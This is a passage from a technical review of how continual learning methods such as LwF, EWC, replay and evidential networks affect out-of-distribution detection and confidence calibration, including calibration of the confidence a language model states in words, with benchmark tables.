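LwF was the least accurate method but the second best at detection, so accuracy is a poor guide to detection performance. Recentring recovered most of the 35-point loss in the iCaRL run, but it improved iCaRL's average by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. That average covers every task at every stage, including recent tasks whose scores had not yet drifted. Across the five methods and both CIFAR datasets, recentring produced an average gain of 3.1 points.

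In a single run on ImageNet split into 100 tasks, BiC gained 6.0 points and DER gained 1.2, but WA lost 4.4. ElAraby and colleagues call the change for WA marginal, which seems inconsistent with a 4.4-point loss.

The repair also needs old data, because the typical energies change whenever the network changes. On CIFAR-10 it used 200 stored images, and between 50 and 100 worked almost as well. The buffer is small, but LwF needs it too and so loses its main advantage of storing no examples.

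### How penalty methods score

Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, combined 15 continual learning methods with 14 detectors on CIFAR-100. They treated classes from later tasks as unfamiliar, whereas ElAraby and colleagues used images from other datasets. With most detectors, LwF, EWC and Synaptic Intelligence (SI) had lower AUROCs than the replay methods. Simple scores such as energy or the highest predicted probability were the most reliable.

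For EWC and SI, the result is weak evidence on whether a weight penalty preserves detection. With ten tasks, both ended at 9.1% accuracy, which is what a network scores if it recognises only the latest ten classes. There is no reason to expect such a network to treat old classes as familiar. The benchmark also used Avalanche's version of EWC, which estimates the importance of weights crudely, from batches.

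LwF retained more, finishing at 25.6% accuracy. Gupta and colleagues also tried three ways of training a network to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. LogitNorm fixes the overall size of the logits during training. Outlier exposure trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. PixMix mixes fractal patterns into the training images. Each cell gives average accuracy over the ten stages, then AUROC using the highest probability as the score.

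| Training | LwF | Replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.6 / 61.3 | 54.4 / 64.8 | 76.3 / 74.5 |
| LogitNorm | 42.5 / 60.6 | 56.8 / 68.5 | 76.4 / 75.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 26.3 / 59.4 | 54.1 / 71.7 | 72.6 / 76.9 |
| PixMix | 47.3 / 64.4 | 56.5 / 68.0 | 77.3 / 76.5 |

With outlier exposure, replay came within three points of standard joint training on detection, but LwF lost 19 points of accuracy and its detection did not improve. A likely reason is that LwF has no old images in its training data to offset the pressure towards low confidence. PixMix, which changes only the inputs, helped both methods.

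### Evidential networks

A Bayesian neural network estimates its lack of knowledge from how much its predictions vary across sampled weights, which takes many forward passes per prediction. An evidential network does this in one pass by treating its outputs as amounts of evidence. For each class $c$, it converts the logit into a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ and sets $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$. The $\alpha_c$ values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / S$, where $S = \sum_c \alpha_c$.

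Vacuity, the lack of evidence, is the number of classes divided by $S$. Dissonance measures how much the evidence conflicts. With three classes:

| Evidence | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first two rows give identical probabilities for different reasons, and an ordinary classifier's probabilities could not tell them apart.

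Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues (*Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2023) trained such a network on CIFAR-100. Its loss combines a classification term, a term that pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero, and a distillation term that penalises differences between its predictions for old classes and the previous model's. The method also replays 20 stored images per class. The table compares it with an ordinary network that uses the same replay and distillation, scored with the best of the other detectors. The false-alarm column gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

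| | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks, evidential | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Five tasks, best other | 67.2% | 90.0% |
| Ten tasks, evidential | 64.4% | 85.9% |
| Ten tasks, best other | 62.5% | 91.1% |

At the end of training, accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary network's. But detection of unfamiliar images was still poor and got worse with each task. After the second of five tasks, 52% of unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar when the threshold was set using current-task images, and 86% when it was set using old-task images. After the fourth task, these rates were 73% and 90%. Vacuity on old classes had risen towards its level on unseen classes, so the network was losing its evidence about the old ones.

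The method of Aguilar and colleagues has a form of the same confidence gap. It computes the evidence for class $c$ as $e^{z_c}$, so the total evidence is $e^{E(x)}$ and vacuity, its measure of uncertainty, ranks inputs exactly as the energy does. Its output penalty compares softened probabilities, which depend mainly on the proportions of the evidence and not on its amount. Aguilar and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.05 and did not test the method without it, so its contribution is unknown.

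### Confidence that a language model states in words

A language model can also include a confidence estimate in its answer. Zhang and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to end each answer with a number between 0 and 1, and trained them by self-distillation, in which the teacher is given an example answer and the student is not. The teacher is nearly certain because the example answer is in its input, and the student learns to copy that certainty.

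Their correction changes only the stated confidence in the distillation targets. The student writes eight answers to each question, and a checker marks them. If three are correct, the target confidence is 0.375 instead of the teacher's value near 1. The table gives the ECE, on a scale from 0 to 1, of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions. Before training it was 0.587.

| Training data | Self-distillation | With the correction |
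|---|---|---|
| Chemistry only | 0.486 | 0.266 |
| Tool use only | 0.599 | 0.358 |
| Tool use, then chemistry | 0.513 | 0.126 |

After both stages, the self-distilled model was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 97%, while the corrected model was right 49% of the time with an average confidence of 44%. Zhang and colleagues say the correction prevents "calibration forgetting", but the test questions were about chemistry, the subject the model had learned last. Self-distillation on chemistry alone gave a calibration error of 0.486, so the earlier stage added only 0.027. The experiment is good evidence that the correction reduces overconfidence, but it does not measure whether confidence estimates on an old task survive training on a new one.

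### What an output penalty would have to anchor

An output penalty should preserve calibration well on the inputs where it applies. If the KL divergence between the old and new predictions for an input is $D$, no class's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. The penalty also preserves the anchor's overconfidence, so it makes sense to calibrate the anchor before using it.

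This guarantee covers only the classes that the penalty compares, which for LwF are the old ones. In the earlier four-class example, an old image's logits stayed at 5 and 0 while those of two new classes rose to 6. LwF's penalty would be zero even if it were computed on that image, yet the probability of the correct class fell from 99% to 16%.

Preserving the probabilities is not enough for energy-based detection of unfamiliar inputs, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit shifts the energy by 5 but leaves all the probabilities and the KL divergence unchanged. A penalty on changes in the probabilities therefore does not prevent such a shift, and neither does a penalty based on the full Fisher matrix, which approximates the same divergence.

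Dark Experience Replay anchors the scale of the logits by matching them on stored inputs. In ElAraby and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, however, it had the lowest energy-based AUROC of the five methods and gained the most from recentring. This may be because it constrains only the stored images. If the new classes' logits grow, unfamiliar images can score higher than old ones whose scores have not changed. WA, which rescales the new classes' output weights to match the old ones, had the highest AUROC and hardly needed recentring. This suggests that the balance between old and new outputs matters more than the old outputs' absolute level. But with a pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100, WA gained 7.4 points from recentring and Dark Experience Replay gained nothing, so the pattern depends on the network.

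LwF can anchor the energy only on new inputs, and anchoring the energy over all classes would be a mistake. The old model gives new inputs a low energy because they are unlike its training data, but the new model should give them a high one. Only the old classes' share of the energy should stay low on these inputs. Keeping the energy of old inputs high would still require old inputs or generated imitations of them.

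Weight penalties might protect the scale of the logits without any data, partly as a side effect. Plain EWC gives each output weight its own importance and ignores interactions between weights, so it resists shifting all the logits together even though that shift leaves the predictions unchanged. Memory Aware Synapses measures importance from the size of the logits, and Liu and Chang criticised it for protecting more than is necessary to preserve the predictions. For detection, that extra protection could help. Gupta and colleagues did not include Memory Aware Synapses in their benchmark, and their EWC networks had forgotten too much to test the idea.
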